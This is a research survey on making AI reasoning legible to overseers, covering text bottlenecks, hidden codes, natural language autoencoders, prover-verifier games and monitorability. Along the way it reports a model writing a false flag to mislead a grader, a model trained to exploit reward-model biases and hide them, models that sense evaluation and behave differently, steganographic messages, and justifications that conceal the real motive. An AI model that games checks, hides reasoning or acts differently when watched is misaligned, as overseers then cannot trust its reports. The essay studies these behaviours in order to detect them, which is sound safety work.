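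In another task, the written text is too short to contain the answer. The model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 tokens, and then predicts the article's next 100 tokens. Training the model to predict from its written text alone raised the average log-probability of the continuation from −3.20 to −2.56 nats. A version that could also see the original passage reached only −2.90. This is odd, because that version had more information, and it suggests that differences of this size partly reflect how well a particular training run went.

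### Damaging the text

Viteri and colleagues tested how much each version relied on its text by damaging the text and measuring how much worse the answers became. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut text from either end, at five levels of severity. On ARC-Challenge, the text-only model lost 25.0 percentage points more than the model that could see the question, averaged over all kinds and levels of damage. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On Wikipedia articles, the difference grew from 0.24 nats with 20% damage to 0.98 nats with 100%.

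This confirms that the restriction works as designed, but some of the result was inevitable. At 100% damage, the text-only model has no information about the question, while the other model still has access to it. The text-only model's sensitivity to damage also doesn't show that people can understand the text, since damage would ruin a private code just as thoroughly and probably sooner.

Addition was the exception, with the text-only model slightly less fragile than the other one, by 1.5 points. Replacing 20% of the characters roughly halved each model's correct answers. The other model could have ignored the damaged text and redone the sum from the question, but it evidently didn't. Viteri and colleagues suggest that it struggled to reconcile the intact numbers with the garbled totals. It may also be unable to add fifteen numbers without writing anything down. If so, the text is a bottleneck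 on this task even when the model can see the question.

On ARC-Challenge, by contrast, most of the text may not have contributed to the text-only model's answer. Cutting tokens from the beginning of the text lowered this model's score by 43.9 points more than the other model's, but cutting from the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. The information the model uses to answer therefore seems to come early in these texts. If that information is the answer itself, the model wrote most of the text after deciding.

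### What GPT-2 can and can't rule out

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's texts to three other models: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, which is much smaller and older. As training on GSM8K progressed, the texts increasingly helped these models predict the correct answers, roughly in step with Llama's own reward. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 should be too weak to decode sophisticated hidden messages, so the texts must carry their reasoning in ordinary language.

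The test does rule out one important kind of private code. The other models took no part in the training, so they could not have learned a secret table like the one in the four-corner example. GPT-2 would have done worse as such a code developed.

But a model can predict the answer without following the reasoning. One of Llama's texts works through a problem about two frogs and correctly concludes that "the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds". GPT-2 only needs to copy the number. It could do this just as well if the preceding sentences were nonsense, or if they contained a code that only Llama could use. The transfer therefore shows that the answer is in plain language, but not that the reasoning is. A better test would be to delete the sentence that gives the answer and ask GPT-2 to finish the problem.

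The Wikipedia task is less open to this objection, because 50 tokens are too few to spell out the next 100. The earlier version of the paper tried GPT-2 on that task, and its predictions again improved together with Llama's. But the two models could improve together without getting the same amount from the text. If Llama gained 1 nat per token and GPT-2 gained 0.3, both curves would rise, and most of what Llama had put into the text could still be unavailable to GPT-2. Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work.

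### Agents that take notes

An older proposal applies a similar restriction to an agent's internal state instead of its answers. It came from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. The standard example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. Training the system on questions that people can answer doesn't determine whether it will report what it knows or what someone watching the screen would believe, because both give the same answer on every training example.

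*ELK Sub* (Hoagy, 2022) proposes making such an agent take notes. The agent plans, as MuZero does, by imagining sequences of moves inside a learned model of the world. Every so often during training, the program interrupts it and makes it write its current state as text. A second model, the Synonymizer, rewords the note without changing its meaning, and the agent must resume planning from the reworded note alone. To teach the agent what words mean, the program sometimes adds helpful descriptions written by people, such as an account of what the next frames of a video will show.

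Training an agent to resume from its own notes, if it worked, would come closer than Markovian training to making private states decodable. Markovian training only requires the text to support an answer, so the text can leave out everything else. An agent that resumes from its notes needs them to include whatever will matter for the rest of its plan.

Rewriting the notes destroys codes that depend on wording, like the choice between "So" and "Therefore", but not codes that depend on meaning. If the agent writes "a moth flew past the camera" whenever the diamond has gone, the Synonymizer may produce "a moth fluttered by the lens", which still signals that the diamond has gone. The organisers of a competition on eliciting latent knowledge had already raised this kind of objection, that a system can hide a message in its choice among plausible details. Hoagy acknowledges it as the proposal's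 biggest flaw.

In *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, Hoagy (2022) suggests removing hidden messages by comparing two agents. Both learn ordinary English from the same kind of text, but nothing makes them choose the same code, so one may mention a moth to mean that the diamond is missing, and the other a flickering light. Training them to read each other's notes would help only until they agreed on a shared code. Hoagy would instead save a copy of each agent from time to time and penalise an agent for any phrase that either its own earlier copy or the other agent's copy would be unlikely to write. The second agent has no reason to mention a moth, so the first learns to leave it out.

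An obvious drawback of the method is that it also penalises true observations that only one of the agents has made. Hoagy points out that the agent may also keep most of the machinery for hiding messages, and the codes could return soon after the penalty stops.

Nobody seems to have built the full agent. Hoagy's later posts don't report a test of one, and from June 2023 they are mostly about sparse autoencoders. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, by Barker and Leonetti, describes an algorithm that puts an agent's internal plans into words, but this is closer to interpreting an agent than to making it work from its notes.

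Two smaller tests of the assumption that hidden codes differ between networks gave opposite results. Hoagy and mishajw (2022), in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, trained networks to compress random strings of binary digits to half their length and then restore them. The training encouraged each number in the compressed version to match one digit from the first half of the string. The numbers did roughly match, but small variations around those values encoded the second half, like the gap between 0.79 and 0.83 in the cancer example. Hoagy and mishajw then froze the restoring networks from eight such pairs and trained new compressors from scratch, with one of the eight restorers chosen at random for each batch. The new compressors quickly learned to pass on the first half but mostly failed to pass on the second. On the second half, the restorers usually did worse than guessing.

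The assumption failed in the second test, which used the bird photographs from the concept bottleneck experiments. In *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoagy (2023) kept each photograph's own labels instead of giving every bird of a species the same ones. A sequentially trained model identified about 40% of the birds and a jointly trained one about 70%, and much of the difference came from extra information in the concept layer. Mixing two joint models during training did nothing to remove this information, because one model's classifier could immediately use most of the extra information in the other's concept predictions, even when the two had never trained together.

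Both models had started from the same pretrained image network, which seems to explain the similarity. Networks trained from scratch didn't share their codes, although they were much less accurate. Language models learn from largely overlapping text, so they may be more like the pretrained pair. If so, two note-taking agents might both settle on the moth.

One of Hoagy's results also bears on GPT-2. The sequential model's classifier had learned only from concept predictions that were under no pressure to carry extra information. Without further training, it still identified more birds when given a joint model's predictions. A reader can evidently benefit from hidden information it was never trained to use, so a text that helps an outside model may still contain more than its plain meaning.

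### Where the answer came from and where the text came from

If a model answers correctly after the question has been removed, all its information about that question came from the written text. An ordinary chain of thought can't guarantee this. Someone who reads the text has the same material as the model, even if the model uses it differently.

The text can be enough to produce the answer without containing the reasoning. The frog problem is about 35 words long and would easily fit into 100 tokens, so the model could copy it out and solve it internally after the original was removed. The model could also write only "108". Neither text would help a person understand how the model solved the problem.

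The method doesn't restrict how the model writes the text, because the model can see the whole question at that stage. Suppose a model assesses loan applications this way. It reads an application, decides to refuse because of the applicant's postcode, and writes that the income is too low for a loan of this size. The program then removes the application, and the model reads its own text and refuses the loan. The refusal follows from the text, even though the text never mentions the postcode. If someone damaged the sentence about income, the decision would probably change. GPT-2 could also predict the refusal.

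Viteri and colleagues don't claim that the text mirrors the model's computation. They acknowledge that the model could work out its answer while reading the question and then write a justification, but they consider this unlikely in practice because of the length limit and the penalty for unusual text. Neither seems like much of an obstacle, since a made-up justification can be short and sound ordinary. The difficulty of the task is probably a better guide to whether the model relies on the text. A model that can't add fifteen numbers without writing has to use the running total it writes down, but it may be able to answer a science question without any written reasoning.

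To check whether the lending model used the postcode, someone would have to change the postcode on the application and leave the income as it was. If the refusal became an approval, the postcode had affected the decision, whatever reason appeared in the text.

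## Can internal activations be translated into text and back?

The lending model's text never mentioned the postcode, but its activations when it decided to refuse might have represented it. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of networks meant to put such activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In one of their examples, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Its written output didn't explain the line, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations explained it as a way to mislead a grader.

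### From activation to text to activation

The method uses three copies of a language model. The target is the model under study. It stays frozen and only supplies activations, each from one layer at one token. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training lowers the average squared error,

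L = E‖s − ŝ(m)‖²,

where *s* is the activation, *m* is the description and ŝ(m) is the reconstructor's guess. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through sampled words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Plain copies of the target model trained badly, because a language model does not normally receive a late-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what came next. They trained both networks on these lists first, which brought the score to about 0.3–0.4. Joint training then raised it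 to 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models.

### What a smaller error guarantees

The reconstructor acts as the decoder *q* in the variational bound. Suppose *q* is a Gaussian distribution centred on the reconstructor's guess, with variance σ² in each of the activation's *d* dimensions. Then

−log q(s | m) = ‖s − ŝ(m)‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) log(2πσ²),

and the bound becomes

I(S; M) ≥ H(S) − (d/2) log(2πσ²) − L / 2σ².

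Because the target is frozen, H(S) is constant, so for a fixed σ² any reduction in *L* raises the bound. Freezing the target also prevents the two networks from lowering the error by shrinking the activations, which an agent could do if it were being trained.

For example, suppose the activation consists of independent Gaussian numbers with a variance of 1. If the reconstructor explains 75% of the variance, the error per number is σ² = 0.25, so the text must carry at least 1 bit about each number. At 35%, roughly the score after the first stage of training, the minimum is 0.31 bits. Real activations aren't so evenly spread, and if most of their variation lies along a few directions, a text can reach the same score with far fewer bits.

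In practice, the method rescales every activation to the same length. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the reward then corresponds to a distribution over directions, which gives the same kind of bound. They also show that this bound can be loose. For example, if an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability, the description "horizontal" rules out two directions and so carries 1 bit. But left and right average to zero, so the best guess given this description has the same expected error as the best guess without it, and the verbalizer gets no reward for that bit.

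Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models all the activations that fit the description instead of making a single guess. The reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and the verbalizer gets more reward when the text helps remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" would get a reward of about 0.69 nats, its full value.

### What keeps the descriptions in English

The reconstruction error does not favour readable text. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the first stage of training, which teaches the verbalizer to write ordinary summaries, and on a KL penalty for drifting from that style. In some early runs without the first stage, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction score rose.

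To look for private codes, they rewrote descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same in an independent test of a released autoencoder. Having another model paraphrase a description worsened reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing it with the description of a different activation.

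These tests catch codes that depend on wording, but a code that depends on meaning, like the moth in the vault, would survive translation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small artificial experiments where he knew what the input contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor relied on. When he substituted a reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer, the share of statements it relied on fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the places where codes had appeared, though it still relied on true statements. Nobody seems to have found codes like these in a full-sized autoencoder, but paraphrasing alone can't rule them out.

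### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an auditing game to test whether the descriptions help an investigator. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

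The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use various tools. It won if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, reports that auditors with the autoencoder but no access to the target's training data won 12–15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

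The improvement is large, although the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The autoencoder did not help it find more of the individual habits. When the auditor could search only the target's pretraining data, which included the invented study, the search worked well without the autoencoder.

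The result may also not come entirely from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. It might have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and filled in the rest from its weights. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation matters too. The source of the information may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters to anyone who treats the description as a record of what the target was computing.

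### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that realises it is in a safety test may behave better than it would otherwise. To detect this awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description at each one, and had a language model judge whether the description indicated awareness of being evaluated. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website.

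These figures are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions is positive. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of being positive, 26% of responses would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning, because the sampled tokens rarely fell where the model wrote about its suspicions.

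Several checks supported the comparison. Steering the target's activations toward or away from awareness of evaluation moved the measure in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tried. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these checks can't show that the model believes it is being tested, because an internal state that represented only artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same results.

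The examples from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this objection. One description that counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can recognise the source of a programming problem without suspecting that someone is watching, and only the suspicion gives it a reason to behave better than usual.

A stronger check would be to change the internal state and see whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for simpler claims. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations halfway through a couplet suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited one description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended on "mouse" or "house" instead.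 A similar test for evaluation awareness would be to suppress that state and see whether the model became more willing to blackmail the engineer.

Researchers can also check a description against a known cause. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, descriptions from well before the switch portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. Researchers can also build a model for the purpose, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), and test whether a reader of its activations can tell evaluation from deployment.

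Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, devised a test with a known answer. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge had to work this out from the autoencoder's description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped.

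This may be a general weakness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests how well a language model can predict how another model's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing report that several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. The question about the lending model is of this kind, so a description that mentioned the postcode would be a good reason to test the model with a changed postcode, but couldn't replace that test.

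### Invented names

The descriptions contain many false details. One source text in Lek and colleagues' study explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's description correctly identifies the topic as someone's real name but gives the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Across four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet another language model could use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time.

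The 76–93% figure probably overstates the error rate, because it counts a claim as unsupported even when it describes something the target inferred but the text didn't state. An invented name is still an error, though, and Dingeto's work helps explain why training doesn't remove it. He changed specific claims in a released autoencoder's descriptions, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of them noticeably affected the reconstruction. The test misses many claims that matter, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most details would make no difference to the reward. Separate classifiers also recovered the general topic from the activations about three times as accurately as specific facts. The activation often seems not to contain the name, while the style the verbalizer learned at the start requires one.

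Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. Denamganaï tested this by using a released autoencoder's reconstructor to score descriptions. The reconstructor scored the right description higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it scored the original higher in only 60% of 35 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. However, Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Given how many claims are false, some of these comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no right answer.

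Longer training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more accurate or useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and in Lek and colleagues' own training runs it rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 steps, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer, while the reconstruction score kept rising. This fits the earlier finding that representations with a higher estimate of mutual information aren't necessarily more useful.

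Some changes reduce the share of unsupported claims. Flow-NLA lowered it from 78% to 61% on one model and by 9 to 12 percentage points on two others, while the descriptions kept about the same amount of useful information. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, but only for the last 50 steps of training, because using it throughout had made the descriptions vague. Such a judge can check only claims about the source text, and an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting a detail more if it recurs at several tokens, because they found that recurring claims were more often true.

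Following that advice takes more computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Training requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations to reduce the number of descriptions. This made it easier to detect invented facts, which show up across a whole passage, but harder to recover a secret word, which shows up mainly at the start of the model's turn.

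### Readers that answer questions

An investigator who already has a question can instead use the language models described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which receive activations and answer questions about them. These models learn from examples with known answers, such as activations from a conversation in which a model was told to discuss quantum mechanics. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers, and its descriptions can include something nobody thought to ask about, as with the supposed Russian speaker.

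A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles invented confident explanations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also lists hallucination and vagueness as problems. Its improved training made the oracles only slightly more capable, though considerably more pleasant to use. Some decoders learn to predict the effect of replacing one activation with another, and researchers can check these predictions by running the experiment.

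All of these readers might reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer only from that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that autoencoders do more. The experiment gave the same text to models that had each been trained to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The descriptions named the right word at 14–27% of positions, which they couldn't have done from the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions each trained to hide a word. The verbalizer could name most of the hidden words from the difference, even before the model had received a user's prompt.

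A model that translates activations into text can learn to leave out information they contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained on activations from models that hide a word stopped reporting the word, although an ordinary oracle could still recover it. Information missing from an oracle's output may therefore still be in the activation.

### Extending the loss to the target

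A natural language autoencoder trains a reader without changing the target model. If an activation stores information in a form that the verbalizer can't put into words, the training won't make the target store it differently. The method therefore belongs with the classifier that read the Sokoban player's plan, even though it uses reinforcement learning and a text bottleneck. The bottleneck lies between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, so the target's own answers don't pass through it.

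Two projects from 2026 change the target model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to report its own internal values, such as the activation of a particular neuron at the word "hello". The same weights then have to both compute the model's states and report them. But a person can learn little from a correct number for one neuron unless they know what that neuron represents.

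Dingeto first tried a seemingly obvious extension of an autoencoder, training the target to move its activations closer to their reconstructions. This made the activations easier to reconstruct by removing information from them, and even newly trained classifiers could no longer recover it. The target predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance measures would not have revealed the loss.

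His alternative, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the target's training and rewards the target for making chosen facts readable to them. The facts come from the text, so the target can't score better by discarding them. In the artificial experiments, new verbalizers trained on the resulting models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the chosen facts were whether particular words had appeared recently. With 64 such words, new classifiers ranked a case where the word had appeared above one where it hadn't 97–99% of the time, compared with 77–80% for a model trained without RECAP. Text from new verbalizers was less reliable, and its claims that a word had appeared were right 44% of the time, up from 6%. The improvement didn't extend to words that Dingeto hadn't chosen, and changing the activations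 where the chosen words were readable barely affected what the model did next.

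## What does decodability cost?

A strict bottleneck can make an agent perform worse, because its output depends on the input only through the public representation and can't use any information the representation leaves out. If the representation can take *N* different values and the right action is equally likely to be any of *K*, the agent can be right at most *N/K* of the time. Suppose a larger Sokoban board had 16 boxes, each equally likely to be the right one to push next, and the agent had to choose based only on one of four phrases. It would be right at most 25% of the time, even if it had worked out the right box internally.

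An auxiliary reward doesn't limit the agent to acting on what its message reveals. The agent could reveal 2 of the 4 bits it knows and still play as well as before by acting on all 4. A small measured drop in performance can therefore mean that the agent is still using information its message leaves out.

The limit also applies to each decision separately. An agent that is allowed to write two phrases before it acts can distinguish all 16 boxes, so a designer can often avoid losing accuracy by giving the agent more time.

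### What a person can read

Fernando and colleagues estimate how fast a person can take in information by reading. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or 4 words a second. At six characters per word and 8 bits per character, that is roughly 190 raw bits a second. They say this is two orders of magnitude less than the optic nerve's 10 million or so bits a second, but the ratio is about 53,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude.

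The raw rate counts the eight bits a computer uses to store each character, but English is predictable enough that each character carries much less information. At 1 bit per character, a common rough estimate, the rate is about 24 bits a second.

The Sokoban agent's memory holds 6,144 numbers. At 32 bits each and without compression, that is 196,608 bits, which would take about 17 minutes to get through at 190 raw bits a second. Following all three revisions of the memory before a move would take about 52 minutes.

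However, people don't need to read all those bits. A plan that gives each of the 64 squares one of four directions or none contains at most 149 bits, which take about 6 seconds to read even at the lower rate. People read far too slowly to get through the whole private state, but fast enough to read the plan, provided that someone can find and display it.

Reading speed limits the agent's performance only if the agent has to wait for the reader. A language model can write out its reasoning and answer immediately, leaving the overseer to read the reasoning later. That reading still takes the overseer's time. At three-quarters of a word per token, a 10,000-token transcript is 7,500 words long and takes half an hour to read.

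### The legibility tax

Rewarding a language model only for correct answers can make its working harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. As training went on, the model solved each problem in several ways within one answer. Its text later became largely unintelligible, although the final number was still right.

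Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then tries to write convincing solutions, which should be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. If the verifier scores a solution below average, the prover's reward is −1. Otherwise, the reward is the amount by which the score exceeds the average, made negative if the solution's correctness doesn't fit the role. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

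The aim is to train a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that no prover of the same kind can fool. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealised version of the game has both properties, but real training only approximates it. The sneaky role seems important, because when they rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, it eventually learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers. Repeating this training over several rounds made the verifiers somewhat more robust, but in a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, people got no better at judging the solutions.

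In the main test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy and speed improved from round to round on the helpful prover's solutions, which by the end were as easy to judge as those of the model before training.

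Training with the prover-verifier game improved accuracy by about half as much as training without it, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% without it. Together with OpenAI's "half", these figures imply that the model started at around 40%.

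The choice of verifier mattered, as we would expect from the theory of usable information. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was ten times weaker than usual. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues caution that they may not have found the best settings for either verifier.

The contractors were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explaining how the prover reached its answer, which their training does not address. In exchange for the lost accuracy, people therefore got solutions they can check, but not necessarily more insight into the prover's internal state.

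They also suspect that their estimate of the tax is too high, because the model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to prove it. They suggest letting one model reason without having to be readable and training another to rewrite the result readably. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2 7B. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier while keeping the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%. A model trained with Kim and Lee's own version of the original game got 22.3%.

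This avoids the loss of accuracy almost by design, since the reward penalises any translation that changes the answer. It's less clear how useful the translation is. Kim and Lee observed that it became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test it on people. More importantly, the reward doesn't require the translator to describe how the solver reached its answer. The lending model could refuse an applicant because of their postcode, and the translator could justify the refusal by their income. Separating the solver from the translator seems a good way to get checkable proofs, but the solver's own text can remain as unintelligible as before.

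### Paying with computation

A designer can also keep accuracy by using more computing time. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI paper, studies monitorability, which is how well a monitor (a model that reads another model's chain of thought) can predict properties of what that model does. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reuses the paper's tests and describes three kinds. The first changes the model's input and checks whether the monitor can detect the change in reasoning behind a change in behaviour. The second uses problems that can only be solved in one of a few known ways. The third checks for evidence that the model relied on a known property of its output.

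Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get a system that is equally capable and easier to monitor. However, this takes more computation per answer. For example, if computation per token is proportional to model size, a model a fifth as large that writes ten times as many tokens uses twice as much computation. A human monitor would also have ten times as much to read, though this may not matter if the monitor is a model.

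This trade works because a small model has to write down steps that a larger one could do internally, much as Llama needed to write down a running total to add fifteen numbers. It doesn't make any particular model report its state more faithfully, and it will stop working on any problem that the small model can also solve without writing.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. (Bricken and colleagues instead restricted how many neurons were active.) Researchers then remove the parts a simple task doesn't need and study the small circuit that remains, though they still have to work out what each neuron stands for. At a given size, sparser weights made circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models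 improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and today's leading language models are far larger. The restriction applies to the whole network, so it affects everything the model does, whereas a concept layer or a written proof affects only what passes through it.

### Pressure to write less

Longer reasoning may be easier to monitor, but developers have a commercial incentive to shorten it because every token costs money and takes time. Many researchers now train models to reason briefly.

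Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, derive a reward for this from the information bottleneck. The chain of thought *Z* should say as much as possible about the correct answer *Y* beyond what the question *X* already gives, while carrying little information overall:

maximise I(Z; Y | X) − β I(X; Z).

A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each token reduces the reward by β times its surprise, −log *Q*, where *Q* is a frozen language model that isn't given the question. At the milder setting, β is 0.00005, so a 10,000-token chain that averages 1 nat of surprise per token loses 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. An ordinary length penalty is the special case in which *Q* assigns every token the same probability.

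With the milder surprise penalty, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 54.5% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 54.4% before, and used 16% fewer tokens. A stronger penalty cut a third of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. At nearly equal output lengths, two smaller models were 1.6 to 3.9 points more accurate when penalised for surprise than when penalised for length. A separate model trained with a length-based method used 65% fewer tokens than its baseline, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam, fell from 38.2% to 24.4%.

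Length penalties can also depend on whether the model has mastered a problem. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalise length only when all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and then only for attempts longer than the median. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points on AIME problems when its responses were 18.8% shorter and 2.7 points when they were 37.5% shorter. Li and colleagues report that further training for accuracy more than recovered such losses. In that experiment, the same model gained about 1 point, but its responses grew back to 97% of their original length.

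How much a model's reasoning can be shortened without losing accuracy depends on how much of it is unnecessary. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a plain length penalty to Llama 3.2 1B, whose solutions to GSM8K problems averaged only 78 tokens before the penalty. The penalty shortened them to 29 tokens and lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) offers an explanation. Early in training, a model's shorter attempts at a problem are often more accurate, so a length penalty mostly removes unnecessary text. That relationship weakens as training continues, and the penalty starts to remove reasoning that the model needs.

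More selective methods reportedly shorten outputs substantially without reducing accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) directs the length penalty at steps that do little to raise the probability of the correct answer, and reports 64.3% shorter reasoning with accuracy up 5.7%. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts training to the difficulty of each problem, and reports responses up to 77% shorter, also with better accuracy.

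These figures don't measure whether people can still follow the reasoning. Some of the cuts surely help. Massoli and colleagues found that their method removes conversational padding and repeated checks, and one of their models had averaged about 17,000 tokens per problem, which would take most of an hour to read. But all these rewards credit text for contributing to the correct answer, and an overseer often wants other information. If the lending model could act on the postcode without mentioning it, a sentence admitting this would use tokens without increasing the reward.

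### Reasoning in vectors

Continuous thoughts relax the capacity limit much further. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while an internal vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits if each number is stored in 16. The network can't use all of those bits, but it doesn't have to reduce each step to a single token. *Selective Latent Thinking* presents the drop from 53.9% to 35.6% as a reason to compress reasoning into vectors instead of shortening the text.

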